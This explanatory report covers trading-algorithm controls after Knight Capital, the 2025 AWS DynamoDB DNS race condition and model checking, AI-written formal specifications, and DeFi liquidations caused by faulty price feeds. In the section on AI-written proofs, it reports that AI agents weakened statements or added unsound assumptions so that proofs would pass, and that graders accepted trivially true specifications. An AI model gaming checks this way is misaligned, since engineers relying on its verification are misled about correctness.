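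Exposure also doesn't measure losses on trades that cancel out. A faulty program that buys a share at $10.05 and sells it at $10.00 loses five cents and ends with the same position it started with. It can repeat this all day without approaching an exposure limit, so a firm that wants to bound its losses also needs a cap on the number of trades or on the running loss. Knight had an automatic shutdown based on losses, but only for certain strategies of one trading group.

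Even a complete set of limits only caps the damage from a decision and does not make the decision correct. If Power Peg had filled each of the 212 small orders twice and then stopped, the excess might well have stayed within any sensible limit for a firm of Knight's size. Spending limits for AI agents likewise cap how much an agent can waste but do not ensure that it buys the right thing.

A stronger check compares what leaves the router with what entered it. The SEC named this as one of the controls that SMARS lacked. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates market supervision in the EU, now expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, specifically to stop loops (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). At Knight, a check like this would have blocked the first surplus order. It would still have let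 Power Peg handle the customer's first 100 shares, because the quantity was right even though the handling was wrong.

### What European law requires

EU law spells out the testing in more detail than the US rule does. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which regulators call RTS 6, covers firms whose programs decide such things as the timing, price or size of an order. UK law has kept it since Brexit. Its main requirements can be set against what happened at Knight:

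| Requirement | What it involves | How it bears on Knight's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance testing | Before a material update, the firm tests that its program works properly with the trading venue's systems and processes the venue's data correctly | Power Peg's orders were acceptable to the venues, which executed about 4 million of them |
| Separate test environment | The firm tests for unintended or disorderly behaviour away from live trading | The fault was on a live server that differed from what Knight meant to install |
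| Controlled deployment | The firm sets limits in advance on the number of instruments and venues, on positions, and on the price, value and number of orders | Enforced limits would have contained the loss |
| Pre-trade limits | Programs block orders outside set prices, values and volumes, and cap the number of messages | A message cap could have stopped the flood, though each order looked normal |
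| Execution throttle | After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches off until a designated person turns it back on | This targets the kind of repetition that Power Peg produced |
| Kill function | The firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders | It cannot reverse completed trades |

Conformance testing shows only that the firm's program and the exchange's program interpret messages the same way. The mismatch at Knight was between two of its own programs, and the exchange had no way to know that a customer had asked for 100 shares rather than 100,000.

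A separate test environment is sensible because a test that sends real orders can do real harm, but someone then has to check that the live system matches the tested one. RTS 6 partly addresses this by requiring a designated person to review any material change before it takes effect, and the firm to record what changed, when, and who made and approved the change. However, a review of the plan alone would not have caught Knight's error, because the plan was to update all eight servers.

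The regulation also requires firms to count every order towards their pre-trade limits as soon as they send it, which closes the gap over unexecuted orders. It treats alerts to staff as an addition to automatic blocks, because alerts alone would be too slow. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, but at Knight's average rate, five seconds was enough for about 7,400 trades and $12 million of unwanted positions before anyone had read the alert.

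A kill function depends on somebody deciding to use it. Knight's staff spent the 45 minutes looking for the fault while the system stayed connected, and the SEC criticised the firm for giving them no clear guidance on when to disconnect. The firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Stopping can also cause problems, because a firm may have customers waiting and positions to offset. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut a program down without disrupting the market. But a firm can set the conditions for stopping in advance, when nobody is under pressure.

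Firms seem to have become better at limits than at testing. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls and most had done the required conformance testing. But some had simulated too narrow a range of market conditions, and those using other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations. The FCA reminded firms with strong controls that they must still test their algorithms properly before release. More recently, it found weaknesses in the testing of trading algorithms at individual wholesale banks, according to Grant Thornton's *Your guide to this week in regulation*.

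### Trading programs that learn

Power Peg malfunctioned after Knight changed its code without retesting it. Retraining a program that learns from market data can also change its behaviour, even if nobody edits the code. ESMA's non-binding briefing therefore lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which firms should consider retesting.

It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests its program only when an update shifts the prices it offers by more than 1%, and each weekly retraining shifts them by 0.2% in the same direction. If the firm compares each version with the one before, it will never retest, even though prices will have moved by about 2% after ten weeks. It would retest in the sixth week if it compared each version with the last one it tested.

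Often the learned component only produces a trading signal, and a conventional program turns the signal into orders. ESMA describes firms that do this with neural networks or generative AI, often with no person involved. The signal is then a transactional input to the conventional program, which may have been tested only on the signals its designers expected. ESMA wants firms to set their pre-trade limits with the full range of possible signals in mind. Firms must also test the limits before use, after major changes to the program that applies them, and after any event suggesting that the limits may not work as designed.

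The briefing adds no test specifically for learned programs, and ESMA acknowledges that neither RTS 6 nor the directive it supplements mentions AI. The briefing relies on existing duties, including an annual review of each firm's algorithms and a requirement that compliance staff understand in general terms how they work. ESMA infers from the compliance requirement that the algorithms should be explainable. That is a demanding standard for a large neural network, and the briefing does not define an adequate explanation. As of February 2026, the EU's AI Act did not class AI-based trading as high-risk, so its strictest obligations did not apply either.

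The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) takes a similar approach. ASIC (2025) estimated that algorithms account for about 85% of trading in Australian listed shares, and it proposed rules for testing and monitoring them, including a kill switch for each firm's algorithms. It also warned that many AI systems might react to the same market conditions in the same way, a danger that testing one firm's program cannot reveal. Fifty firms with limits of $100 million each could put $5 billion of shares on the market at once without any firm breaching its limit.

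The News International's *AI outpaces regulation, Europe's top bankers and regulators warn* reports that some analysts have suggested market-wide stops that would restrict AI trading. In the same article, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said that some of these technologies now change in weeks or months, too fast for the traditional rulemaking cycle.

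## The out-of-date check that took down part of Amazon's cloud in 2025

Knight's servers disagreed because one of them was running old code. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, three copies of a program were running the same code and reading their instructions in the same way. Late on 19 October 2025, one of them acted on a check that had gone out of date, and another then deleted the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, for the whole Northern Virginia region. For almost three hours, programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB there. Other AWS services that rely on the database failed too, and the disruption lasted until the following afternoon. Signal stopped working, and Slack and Zoom had problems, according to Gergely, in *What caused the large AWS outage?*

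### Three programs with one directory to update

A program finds DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, which returns the numerical address of a load balancer. The load balancer passes the request to one of many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and AWS keeps adding capacity and steering traffic around faults, so it uses software to update the DNS records.

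AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two components involved. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly issues a new plan, which lists them and sets how much traffic each should receive. The Enactor carries out the plan by changing the records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors do the same work in separate groups of data centres, so the records stay current even if two Enactors fail.

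Each plan is a transactional input. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked that the plan was newer than the one already in place. It made this check once, then updated DynamoDB's names one by one. When it finished, it ran a clean-up that deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied.

Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of a talk by the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard, explains how one Enactor fell behind. An Enactor had to hold a lock on a name before changing that name's records, and if another Enactor held the lock, it waited and tried again. That night, one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row, while the Planner issued more plans and the other Enactors applied them. The lock stopped two Enactors from changing the same name at once, but the delayed Enactor had checked that its plan was newer before it began waiting, and by the time it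 got the lock, that was no longer true.

This is a race condition, a fault that appears only when programs running at the same time take their steps in a particular order. In an example with invented numbers, Plan 9 is active at the start, and the clean-up deletes any plan more than five versions older than the one the Enactor has just applied.

| Step | What happens | Active plan |
|---|---|---|
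| 1 | Enactor 1 checks plan 10 against plan 9, finds it newer, and then has to wait | 9 |
| 2 | Enactor 2 checks plan 20 against plan 9 and finds it newer | 9 |
| 3 | Enactor 2 writes plan 20 | 20 |
| 4 | Enactor 1 stops waiting and writes plan 10 | 10 |
| 5 | Enactor 2's clean-up deletes every plan below 15, including plan 10 | None, so DynamoDB has no addresses |

After the real deletion, a program that looked up DynamoDB got a reply that reported success but contained no addresses. The reply was well formed, came from the right server and matched the contents of the directory.

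The next plan should have repaired the directory quickly. However, each update also saved a pointer to the plan it replaced, so that operators could go back to it, and the Enactors' code could not handle a missing plan. Route 53 accepts either all the changes in an update or none, so every later update failed completely. Many of the staff's repair tools also relied on the Enactors. Hundreds of alarms went off, and Howard said one pointed directly to the cause, but it took 15 minutes to sort through the rest. Staff restored the last of the records at 2:25 am Pacific time, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the deletion.

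### Searching every order of steps

A model of this failure can leave out almost everything about DynamoDB and track only the number of the active plan, the set of deleted plans and, for each Enactor, the plan it holds and the step it has reached. Each Enactor checks, writes and cleans up, in that order. An Enactor skips the last two steps if the check fails, and it cannot write a deleted plan.

Let *a* be the number of the active plan, *a*′ its number after the next step, and *D* the set of deleted plans. As before, □ means "at every future moment". Two specifications seem reasonable:

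- No Enactor ever deletes the active plan: □(*a* ∉ *D*).
- The number of the active plan never falls: □(*a*′ ≥ *a*).

The model checker starts with plan 9 active and both Enactors about to check. Either Enactor could move first, so there are two possible next states. The checker tests both specifications on each state, works out the possible next states, and repeats until it finds no new ones. If it tries shorter sequences first, it finds the plan number falling from 20 to 10 after four steps and the deletion after five. Its counterexample is the sequence in the table. The same search works for anything with distinct steps, including AI agents' workflows.

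Two Enactors with three steps each can interleave in 20 ways, and four of these delete the active plan. A tester could try all 20, but three processes with ten steps each can interleave in 30!/(10!)³ ways, or about 5.55 trillion. A million test runs would cover at most one order in every 5.5 million, and probably far fewer, because the same few orders recur when every program runs at its usual speed. The order that broke DynamoDB required one Enactor to lose the lock repeatedly. Howard said that a unit test might run a million times without producing it, and that an engineer who saw a single failure might blame a glitch and retry.

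A model checker can handle these numbers because it tracks states instead of orders. A process with ten steps can be at any of 11 points, so three such processes have 11³ = 1,331 combinations of positions. There are more states than that, since the same positions can occur with different active plans, but a huge number of orders pass through each state, and the tool needs to explore each state only once.

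In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) used a tool called Spin to build such a model from AWS's public summary. The model had one Planner and two Enactors. Spin stored 23,201 states and reached already stored states 11,239 times before it reported a violation. In its counterexample, the slower Enactor replaces plan 4 with plan 3, and the faster one deletes plan 3. Younas points out that he had the benefit of hindsight. He first wrote a more complicated specification, and realized only after rereading AWS's summary that he could simply require that the active plan never be deleted.

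The result also depends on what the model treats as a single step. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes using ChatGPT to translate Younas's model into TLA+, a mathematical language for specifying systems. The translation treated all of an Enactor's work as one step, so nothing could delay an Enactor halfway through and the race could not occur. The race appeared once the blogger split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. The original translation would have passed the check because it left out the condition that caused the failure. A model of flight plans with unique waypoint names would have passed in the NATS case for the same reason.

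### Checking at the moment of writing

Younas fixed his model by making the check and the write a single step that nothing can interrupt. In the example, Enactor 1 would then compare plan 10 with plan 20 when it tried to write, and discard plan 10. Each Enactor now has two steps, and the steps can interleave in six ways, none of which violates either specification.

A short proof also shows that, with this repair, no clean-up can delete the active plan, for any number of Enactors and plans. An Enactor writes only if its plan has a higher number than the active one, and no other step changes the active plan, so by induction the active plan's number never falls. Once an Enactor has written plan *p*, the active number is therefore always at least *p*, and that Enactor's clean-up deletes only plans older than *p*.

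Route 53's all-or-nothing updates offer a way to do this. According to Howard, each update began with a request to delete the lock record, specifying the contents the Enactor had last read. If the contents had changed, the deletion failed and so did the rest of the update. The Enactors could use a similar record for the plan number, so that an update prepared while plan 9 was active would fail once plan 20 had replaced it.

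The second specification is stricter than AWS's design. If Enactor 1 had been holding plan 18 instead of plan 10, its late write would have lowered the number from 20 to 18, but the clean-up would not have deleted plan 18, and the next plan would soon have replaced it. Howard said that the designers had considered and accepted small steps back, but had never imagined a step back to a plan old enough for the clean-up to delete. A model checker would have reported the small steps as violations too. Those reports might have annoyed the designers, but they might also have made them ask how far back a step could go.

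Both specifications are safety properties, so neither covers the fault that stopped later updates. An Enactor that gets stuck violates a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. In this case, the property might be that some Enactor eventually applies a newer plan as long as the Planner keeps issuing them. To catch the fault, the model would also need to include the pointer to the replaced plan, because without it the simulated Enactors would recover at the next update.

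### False reports after the addresses came back

DynamoDB was working again by 2:40 am, but much of the disruption came afterwards, as AWS's other programs acted on one another's reports. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, has a manager program that holds a lease on each physical machine and checks the machine's state every few minutes. These checks relied on DynamoDB, so they failed and the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but EC2 does not start new ones on a machine without a lease, so it returned "insufficient capacity" errors to customers even though it had the machines.

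When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew all the leases. There were so many that requests timed out before it could complete them and then went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am its engineers began limiting new work and restarting the managers, which cleared the queues. All the leases had been renewed by 5:28 am.

EC2 could then start new servers, but the system that sends them their network settings had a backlog, so some started without a working connection. A separate health checker was already testing these servers for the load balancers. It removed the unreachable ones from DNS, put them back when a later test succeeded, then removed them again. The extra work overloaded the health checker, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic procedure that took whole groups of load balancers out of service, including some healthy ones.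 Engineers turned the procedure off at 9:36 am, which brought the healthy capacity back.

AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This only caps the damage, as an exposure limit does at a trading firm.

The AWS Support Center, where customers report problems, failed in a different way. It switched to another region as designed. It used a separate program's account information to determine who could have access, and was designed to bypass that program if a request failed. But the program returned invalid responses instead of failing, and the Support Center used them, locking out legitimate customers until 2:40 am.

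Engineers often test for failures of the first kind. Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, report that Amazon's shopping site ran 733 experiments with deliberate faults before its Prime Day sale in 2024. They say AWS's tool for this injects faults such as error messages, pauses and failed servers. To test for the Support Center's failure, engineers would have had to inject a wrong answer that looked normal. The Support Center could also have monitored its refusals. If it is refusing nearly every customer, it is much more likely that the account program has failed than that they have all lost access at once. But bypassing the program in that case could let in someone who should not have access.

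### What Amazon had modelled

Amazon has used model checking since 2011, and one of its early successes was with the database DynamoDB. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes how an engineer wrote informal proofs of the way DynamoDB copied data between machines, and tested it on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He then described the algorithm in TLA+, and a model checker found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose customers' data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps. Another engineer modelled a known bug in a different system. The model checker found the bug in seconds, then found that it could still occur after the team's proposed fix, which had already passed review, so the team needed a stronger fix.

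Newcombe and colleagues also reported one limit of the method: they had no practical way to use it to predict when a brief slowdown would make programs retry, add to the load and slow the system further. The queue of EC2 leases seems to have failed in this way. Brooker and Desai call such failures metastable, because the system stays overloaded after the original cause has gone. They report that AWS increasingly studies them by simulating the system's behaviour under load.

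By 2025 AWS had added several other methods. Many of its engineers had found TLA+ hard to learn, so they now also use P, a language in which a programmer describes a system as a set of state machines that exchange messages. AWS used P when it changed S3, its storage service, so that a read always returns the latest write. AWS also uses deterministic simulation, in which engineers run the real program on a single thread and control the timing and order of steps. A tester could pause Enactor 1 after its check, let Enactor 2 write plan 20, and then release Enactor 1. Running the real program avoids any mismatch between a model and the code, but it tests only the orders that someone chooses or the simulator tries.

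AWS had models of many parts of DynamoDB, but not of the system that manages its DNS records. After the outage, Howard's team built a model of that system in TLA+ with the help of Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, working from old design documents and comments in the code. The model showed that the original design was correct, but the code had diverged from it in small details over time. A model written at the start would therefore have passed its checks, and Howard acknowledged that it might not have prevented the outage.

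Newcombe and colleagues had warned of this gap ten years earlier. Engineers most often asked them how they knew that the code matched the verified design, and they answered, "we do not know". They still thought verifying designs was worthwhile, because code that faithfully follows a faulty design is almost certainly wrong.

The team used Amazon Q to find where the source code running on the day differed from the model. Some differences were deliberate simplifications, such as the model's fixed queue of plans, whereas the real Planner keeps producing them. Others had led to the race. The team changed the code and ran the comparison again, and Amazon Q reported that the fault was gone. The repair was ready on 22 October and in use worldwide by 28 October. In the meantime, AWS had turned off the Planner and Enactors everywhere and left the directory as it was.

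The model checker covered every order of steps in the model, but the evidence that the model matched the code was weaker, because it came from an AI, Amazon Q, reading both. When the team had Amazon Q search the logs for the start of the failure, it gave 6:49:33 UTC, the time of an effect of the deletion, although the failure had begun at 6:48. The team could correct this error because they knew the right time, but they had no known answer to check against if Amazon Q overlooked a difference between the model and the code.

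AWS also has a tool called PObserve, which compares logs from a running system with its model in P and reports any behaviour that the model does not allow. It can detect a divergence only once it appears in the logs. A log check for deletion of the active plan would have reported nothing until the plan was deleted. A check on the plan's number could have given an earlier warning if any Enactor had already replaced a plan with a slightly older one.

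### When AI writes the models and the proofs

Keeping a model in step with changing code takes skilled work, which AI is making much faster and cheaper. *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) reports that one part of IronFleet, an earlier verified system for keeping copies of data consistent, took 3.7 person-years, or about 7,700 working hours. Its own AI-run project on a similar protocol took 17 active hours, though the two are not directly comparable because the newer project relies on more unverified software. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI models on proofs about real systems written in TLA+, found that GPT-6.1 Sol could complete one of a pair of tasks for $8 to $12, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Terra, needed $516.

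*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about running code rather than a design. AI agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 102 days for less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus computer rental. The proof covers the compiled program, so the source code cannot diverge from it unnoticed. People still sent the agents 6,058 prompts. Most simply told them to finish a proof, but the longer ones tended to be decisions about which abstraction to use.

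An AI can also write a model from the current code, which would deal with the kind of drift that AWS found. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) reports that a program using Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote such a model of etcd, a database that many cloud systems use for shared settings. The AI chose its own specification, and the counterexample to it matched a bug that etcd's developers had not yet fixed. In *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs*, an AI agent wrote specifications for the software that isolates virtual machines on Android and found four serious, previously unknown bugs.

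A model written from code can still omit something important. For example, a model of the Enactors might leave out the pointer to the replaced plan. *AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo and colleagues, 2026) guards against omissions by requiring every line of a program's logic to correspond to a statement in the proof. Taking the specification from the code is also risky, because the AI may describe a fault as the intended behaviour.

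A proof checker rejects any step that does not follow, so nobody has to trust an AI's proof. But the checker cannot catch a mistake in the statement being proved, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program meant to sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specifications for the Enactors have the same weakness. An Enactor that never applies a plan satisfies them, because it never deletes the active plan or lowers its number, but the directory goes steadily out of date.

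AI agents can make such mistakes more likely. In the case studies in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026), they tended to weaken a statement or add an unsound assumption if that made the proof succeed. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) found that a common way of grading AI-written TLA+ would accept a specification that defined the required property as TRUE. When they compared behaviour instead, 38% of Claude Opus 4.8's specifications were correct, although 80% were valid TLA+. Stronger models have come out since, and the test did not let the AI run the model checker and correct its work. But an agent that can run the checker still needs another way to find out whether it is checking the right property.

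Human review catches many of these errors. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports on a set of 300 programming problems with formal specifications, 14 of which were wrong. Reviewers alone found nine of the 14, each after a proof about the wrong statement had already succeeded. They missed two others, which proof attempts exposed. The numbers are small, but they suggest using both human review and proof.

AI can make the review easier. In Amster and colleagues' method, one AI model translates the formal specification into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second compares the translation with the requirement. They tested it on 182 mismatched pairs of requirements and specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier had accepted the code in every case. The method caught 94.5% of the mismatches and wrongly rejected about 8% of the correct pairs.

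Translated this way, the second specification for the Enactors would read something like "the service never returns to an earlier plan". An AI comparing that with a written requirement that the number never fall would find that they match. An operator would object, because AWS keeps old plans so that its staff can return to one if a new plan is bad.

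## Verified lending programs that acted on unverified prices

AWS's engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses by hand after the 2025 outage, but nobody can reverse the sale when a blockchain lending program sells a borrower's deposit because of a wrong price. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. A program on it runs whenever someone sends it a valid transaction, and no operator can cancel the result once the ledger has recorded it.

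Since mistakes are permanent, the companies behind these programs spend heavily on checking the code, and several have paid for formal proofs about it. The proofs cover what the program does with a price, which it gets from a price feed, a service that reports market prices. In 2020 and again in 2026, verified programs sold the deposits behind sound loans because a price was wrong.

### How the program decides to sell

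In a typical program, lenders put money into a pool. A borrower deposits one digital currency as security and borrows another from the pool. The deposit must be worth more than the loan, because the program cannot pursue anyone for an unpaid debt. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations*, define a health factor for each loan:

*H* = (value of the deposit × *t*) / value of the debt

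Here *t* is the share of the deposit that counts as security, for example 75%. When *H* falls below 1, anyone may repay part of the debt and take a matching part of the deposit, plus a bonus. This process, called liquidation, protects the lenders by reducing the debt while the deposit can still cover it.

Almost all liquidators are bots. They don't need their own money, because they can borrow it, liquidate the loan and repay what they borrowed in a single transaction. Qin and colleagues counted 28,138 liquidations by four lending programs over about two years. In nearly three quarters of them, the liquidator paid an above-average transaction fee, which suggests that liquidators race to be first. A wrong price can therefore do damage even if it lasts only a short time.

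For example, a borrower deposits $1,500 and borrows 1,000 DAI, a digital currency designed to stay at one dollar. With *t* at 75%, the health factor is 1,125/1,000, or 1.125, so the loan is sound. If the feed then falsely reports DAI at $1.30, the debt appears to be $1,300 and the health factor drops to 0.87. A bot repays half the debt with 500 DAI that it bought elsewhere for about $500. The program values this at $650, adds an 8% bonus and gives the bot $702 of the deposit. At the false price the health factor is still below 1, so a second bot can repay half the remaining debt on the same terms.

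| | Deposit | Debt | Health factor at the false price | What the borrower really has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sale | $1,500 | 1,000 DAI | 0.87 | $500 |
| After the first sale | $798 | 500 DAI | 0.92 | $298 |
| After the second sale | $447 | 250 DAI | 1.03 | $197 |

The borrower has lost $303, of which $60 is the normal bonus on 750 DAI. The other $243 was lost because the program used the false price twice, first to decide whether to sell and then to decide how much of the deposit to hand over.

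### The price of DAI on one exchange

Something very similar happened at Compound, then one of the largest lending programs, on 26 November 2020. According to The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* (2020), the price of DAI briefly rose by 30% on Coinbase Pro, the exchange from which Compound took its prices. Liquidators took $88.4 million of deposits from 124 users. The Block disputes a tracking service's figure of $103 million. The total had been $6.3 million on a day with many liquidations that July. In the largest single liquidation, BitPush reports, a bot repaid 46.2 million DAI of debt and took 49.8 million DAI of deposits. The debt and the deposits were both in DAI, so the false price affected both equally and the borrower lost only the liquidator's bonus of 3.6 million DAI.

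Compound's feed did have a safeguard. OpenZeppelin (2020), a security firm that had audited it four months earlier, explained that the feed compared each reported price with a time average from Uniswap, a blockchain-based exchange, and rejected any price too far from that average. BitPush gives the permitted difference as 20%. OpenZeppelin also explained that the reported prices came from a single account rather than a median of several sources.

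Accounts differ on where the price rose. BeInCrypto says the peak was $1.34 and occurred only on Coinbase, whereas BitPush says DAI also rose on Uniswap but stayed stable on two other exchanges, Kraken and Bitfinex. The feed's rule supports BitPush's account, because the feed could have accepted $1.30 only if Uniswap's average had also risen. With that average at $1, a 20% band would have excluded any price above $1.20, or above $1.25 if the 20% is measured from the reported price. The safeguard depended on Coinbase and Uniswap not going wrong together, and NATS had made a similar assumption about its two converters.

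The price message would have passed the checks on form, origin and timeliness. It accurately reported a price at which people traded DAI on Coinbase, but that price did not reflect what DAI was worth. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, told The Block that some people thought the program had worked flawlessly, while others thought it was badly designed because it relied on one exchange. Both groups could be right, since the first was talking about verification and the second about validation.

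The liquidations were not reversed. A proposal to compensate the borrowers with 8% of the liquidated value failed by a wide margin, according to Decentralise's *Compound's Reimbursement Proposal Fails*.

### A safeguard that lowered the price

The case of Aave, another large lending program, on 10 March 2026 involved no market movement. It concerned wstETH, a token that represents ether (the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain) that is earning rewards for its holder. As the rewards build up, one wstETH becomes worth slightly more ether. By that March, one wstETH was worth about 1.229 ether, and the ratio was rising by 0.06% to 0.08% a week.

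A thief who could inflate this ratio could borrow far more than a deposit was worth, so Aave caps it. LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) gives the formula:

cap = *S* + *g* × (time now − *T*)

*S* is a past value of the ratio, *T* is the time of that value, and *g* is the fastest growth allowed. Aave uses the actual ratio or the cap, whichever is lower. In Aave DAO's *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*, the token holders who govern Aave voted to let an automated program update these values, instead of relying on infrequent votes. Chaos Labs, a risk-management company, ran the program.

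The stored value of *S* was 1.1572, and nobody had updated it for more than a year. Chaos Labs explains in its *Post-Mortem* (2026) that the program tried to set *S* to 1.2282, the ratio from seven days earlier, and *T* to that date. But Aave's code let *S* rise by at most 3% every three days, so *S* went up only to 1.1919. *T* had no such limit and moved to seven days earlier. Adding a week's permitted growth to 1.1919 gave a cap of 1.1939, well below the true ratio, so the reported price of wstETH fell by 2.85%.

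That was enough because many borrowers had deposited wstETH and borrowed ether. The two prices normally move together, so these borrowers had kept their health factors close to 1. In about two minutes, bots made 47 liquidations against 34 accounts and repaid about $26.6 million of debt. The price stayed wrong for just over four hours. TokenLogic (2026), in *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, put the borrowers' loss at about 512 ether, then worth roughly $1 million, and proposed that Aave's treasury refund it. Companies that had profited returned some of the money, but the sales were final.

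The value 1.1919 was within the limit on *S* and the date was within any limit on *T*, but the combination was wrong. With *S* at 1.1919, the cap would have exceeded the true ratio only if *T* had been more than four months in the past. The cap formula assumed that the two values belonged together, and no other part of the system guaranteed that they did.

Chaos Labs at first called this a configuration problem, not a design flaw in either part. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, a response from another of Aave's risk advisers, traces the cause to the updating program, because the 3% limit was a fixed, public property of the code it was updating. LlamaRisk adds that the failure would have happened every time, so running the update first on a copy of the blockchain would have revealed it. LlamaRisk's account seems the better one. Chaos Labs later accepted responsibility and pointed to thousands of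 safe updates by its systems, but this was this particular program's first update, and its tests had not covered a value of *S* left unchanged for so long.

A cruder error affected a smaller lending program, Moonwell, on 15 February 2026. The dollar price of cbETH, another token that represents ether, is the cbETH-to-ether ratio multiplied by ether's dollar price. Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026) reports that a new configuration left out the multiplication, so the program used the ratio alone and valued cbETH at about $1.12 instead of about $2,200. At that price, a bot that repaid $1,000 of debt could take some 890 cbETH, worth almost $2 million. Liquidators took about 1,096 cbETH in all, leaving Moonwell with $1.78 million of loans with no collateral. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*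 notes that a different wrong price had cost Moonwell almost $3.7 million three months earlier.

### What the proofs covered

Aave had commissioned formal verification of the second version of its program, which the verification company Certora worked on from August to October 2020. The 2026 failure was in the third version. Certora's tool turns the program and a rule into one large logical formula and gives it to an SMT solver, software that searches for values that make a formula true, including formulas with arithmetic. Here, those values are a starting state and inputs that would break the rule. Any that the solver finds are a counterexample. If it proves that there are none, the rule holds for every input the formula covers.

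The most important rule in Certora's *Formal Verification of Aave’s protocol-V2* (2020) is that, for each currency, *R* ≥ *D* − *B*, where *R* is the number of tokens the program holds, *D* is the number it owes to depositors and *B* is the number that borrowers owe to it. This is narrower than the common summary of the rule, "the program can always repay its depositors".

The proof goes through the operations one at a time. A deposit of *x* tokens adds *x* to both *R* and *D*. A loan takes *x* from *R* and adds *x* to *B*. Withdrawals and repayments do the reverse. None of these can make the inequality false, so if the rule holds at the start, it continues to hold. Interest increases both *D* and *B*, so the rule requires that the program never credit depositors with more than it charges borrowers.

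This rule counts tokens and uses no prices, so a loan of 100 tokens counts as 100 tokens even if the deposit behind it is gone. A program could satisfy the rule while holding $1.78 million of unsecured loans, as Moonwell did. It could also satisfy the rule while its borrowers lost 512 ether, as Aave's did, because the rule protects depositors and Aave's depositors lost nothing.

Another of Certora's rules did involve prices. It required that a user whose health factor is above 1 cannot do anything that takes it below 1. Certora listed this rule as not yet formally specified and deferred the liquidation function to a future version. But even a complete proof would have used the health factor that the program calculates from the reported price. The result would resemble the proofs that a rational agent never chooses an option it *believes* to be unsafe.

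Consensys (2020), which reviewed the same version of Aave, wrote in its list of trust assumptions that a malicious price feed could lead to theft. Compound's *Security* states that Certora verified the Compound program against a set of security principles, with checks built into the process for changing the code. OpenZeppelin (2019) left the price feed out of its audit of Compound and assumed that it would be available and honest.

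One can prove something useful about prices by making the assumption explicit. Suppose that the reported value of a deposit is never more than a fraction *e* below its true value, and that the value of the debt is correct. The calculated health factor is then at least (1 − *e*) times the true one, so the program will never liquidate a loan whose true health factor is 1/(1 − *e*) or more. For an error of 2.85%, this threshold is about 1.03, and the Aave loans that bots liquidated were those below roughly that level. A borrower could use this result to choose a safety margin, but somebody would still have to make sure that the error does not exceed *e*.

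Certora also found a fault that matters more when a feed is wrong. A liquidation removes both debt and part of the deposit, and the bonus is fixed. With a bonus of *b*, a liquidation raises the health factor only when that factor is already above *t*(1 + *b*). For a threshold of 75% and a bonus of 8%, the dividing line is 0.81. If the feed in the earlier example had reported DAI at $1.40, the health factor would have started at 0.80, and every sale would have lowered it further. Certora listed this as a known issue that was unlikely in practice because it would take drastic price changes. Market prices seldom change that much in an instant, but Moonwell's missing multiplication produced a change of 99.95%.

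### When the program's own arithmetic is wrong

On 3 November 2025, a thief took more than $100 million from Balancer, a blockchain exchange whose programs hold pools of currencies and calculate exchange rates from the amounts in each pool. This loss was different because the fault was in how the program rounded, so the thief didn't need a false price from anyone.

Blockchain programs store amounts as whole numbers of very small units. When a trader asked for a fixed amount of a currency, Balancer's program multiplied the amount by a scaling factor, rounded down, and calculated what the trader owed from the result. In a made-up example, a request for 9 units with a factor of 1.1 gives 9.9, which rounds down to 9, so the trader pays about 9% too little. On a request for 9 billion units, the rounding makes no noticeable difference. The thief first traded until a pool held only a few units of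 one currency, then made many tiny trades in a single transaction, each at a discount. In a code comment, the developers acknowledged that the program rounded every amount in the same direction and described the expected effect as minimal.

A rule that needs no outside information could have caught this. One candidate is that no trade may reduce the value of a share in the pool under the pool's own formula. The solver would search for a trade that breaks the rule, and a small amount like the 9 units above would be an obvious counterexample.

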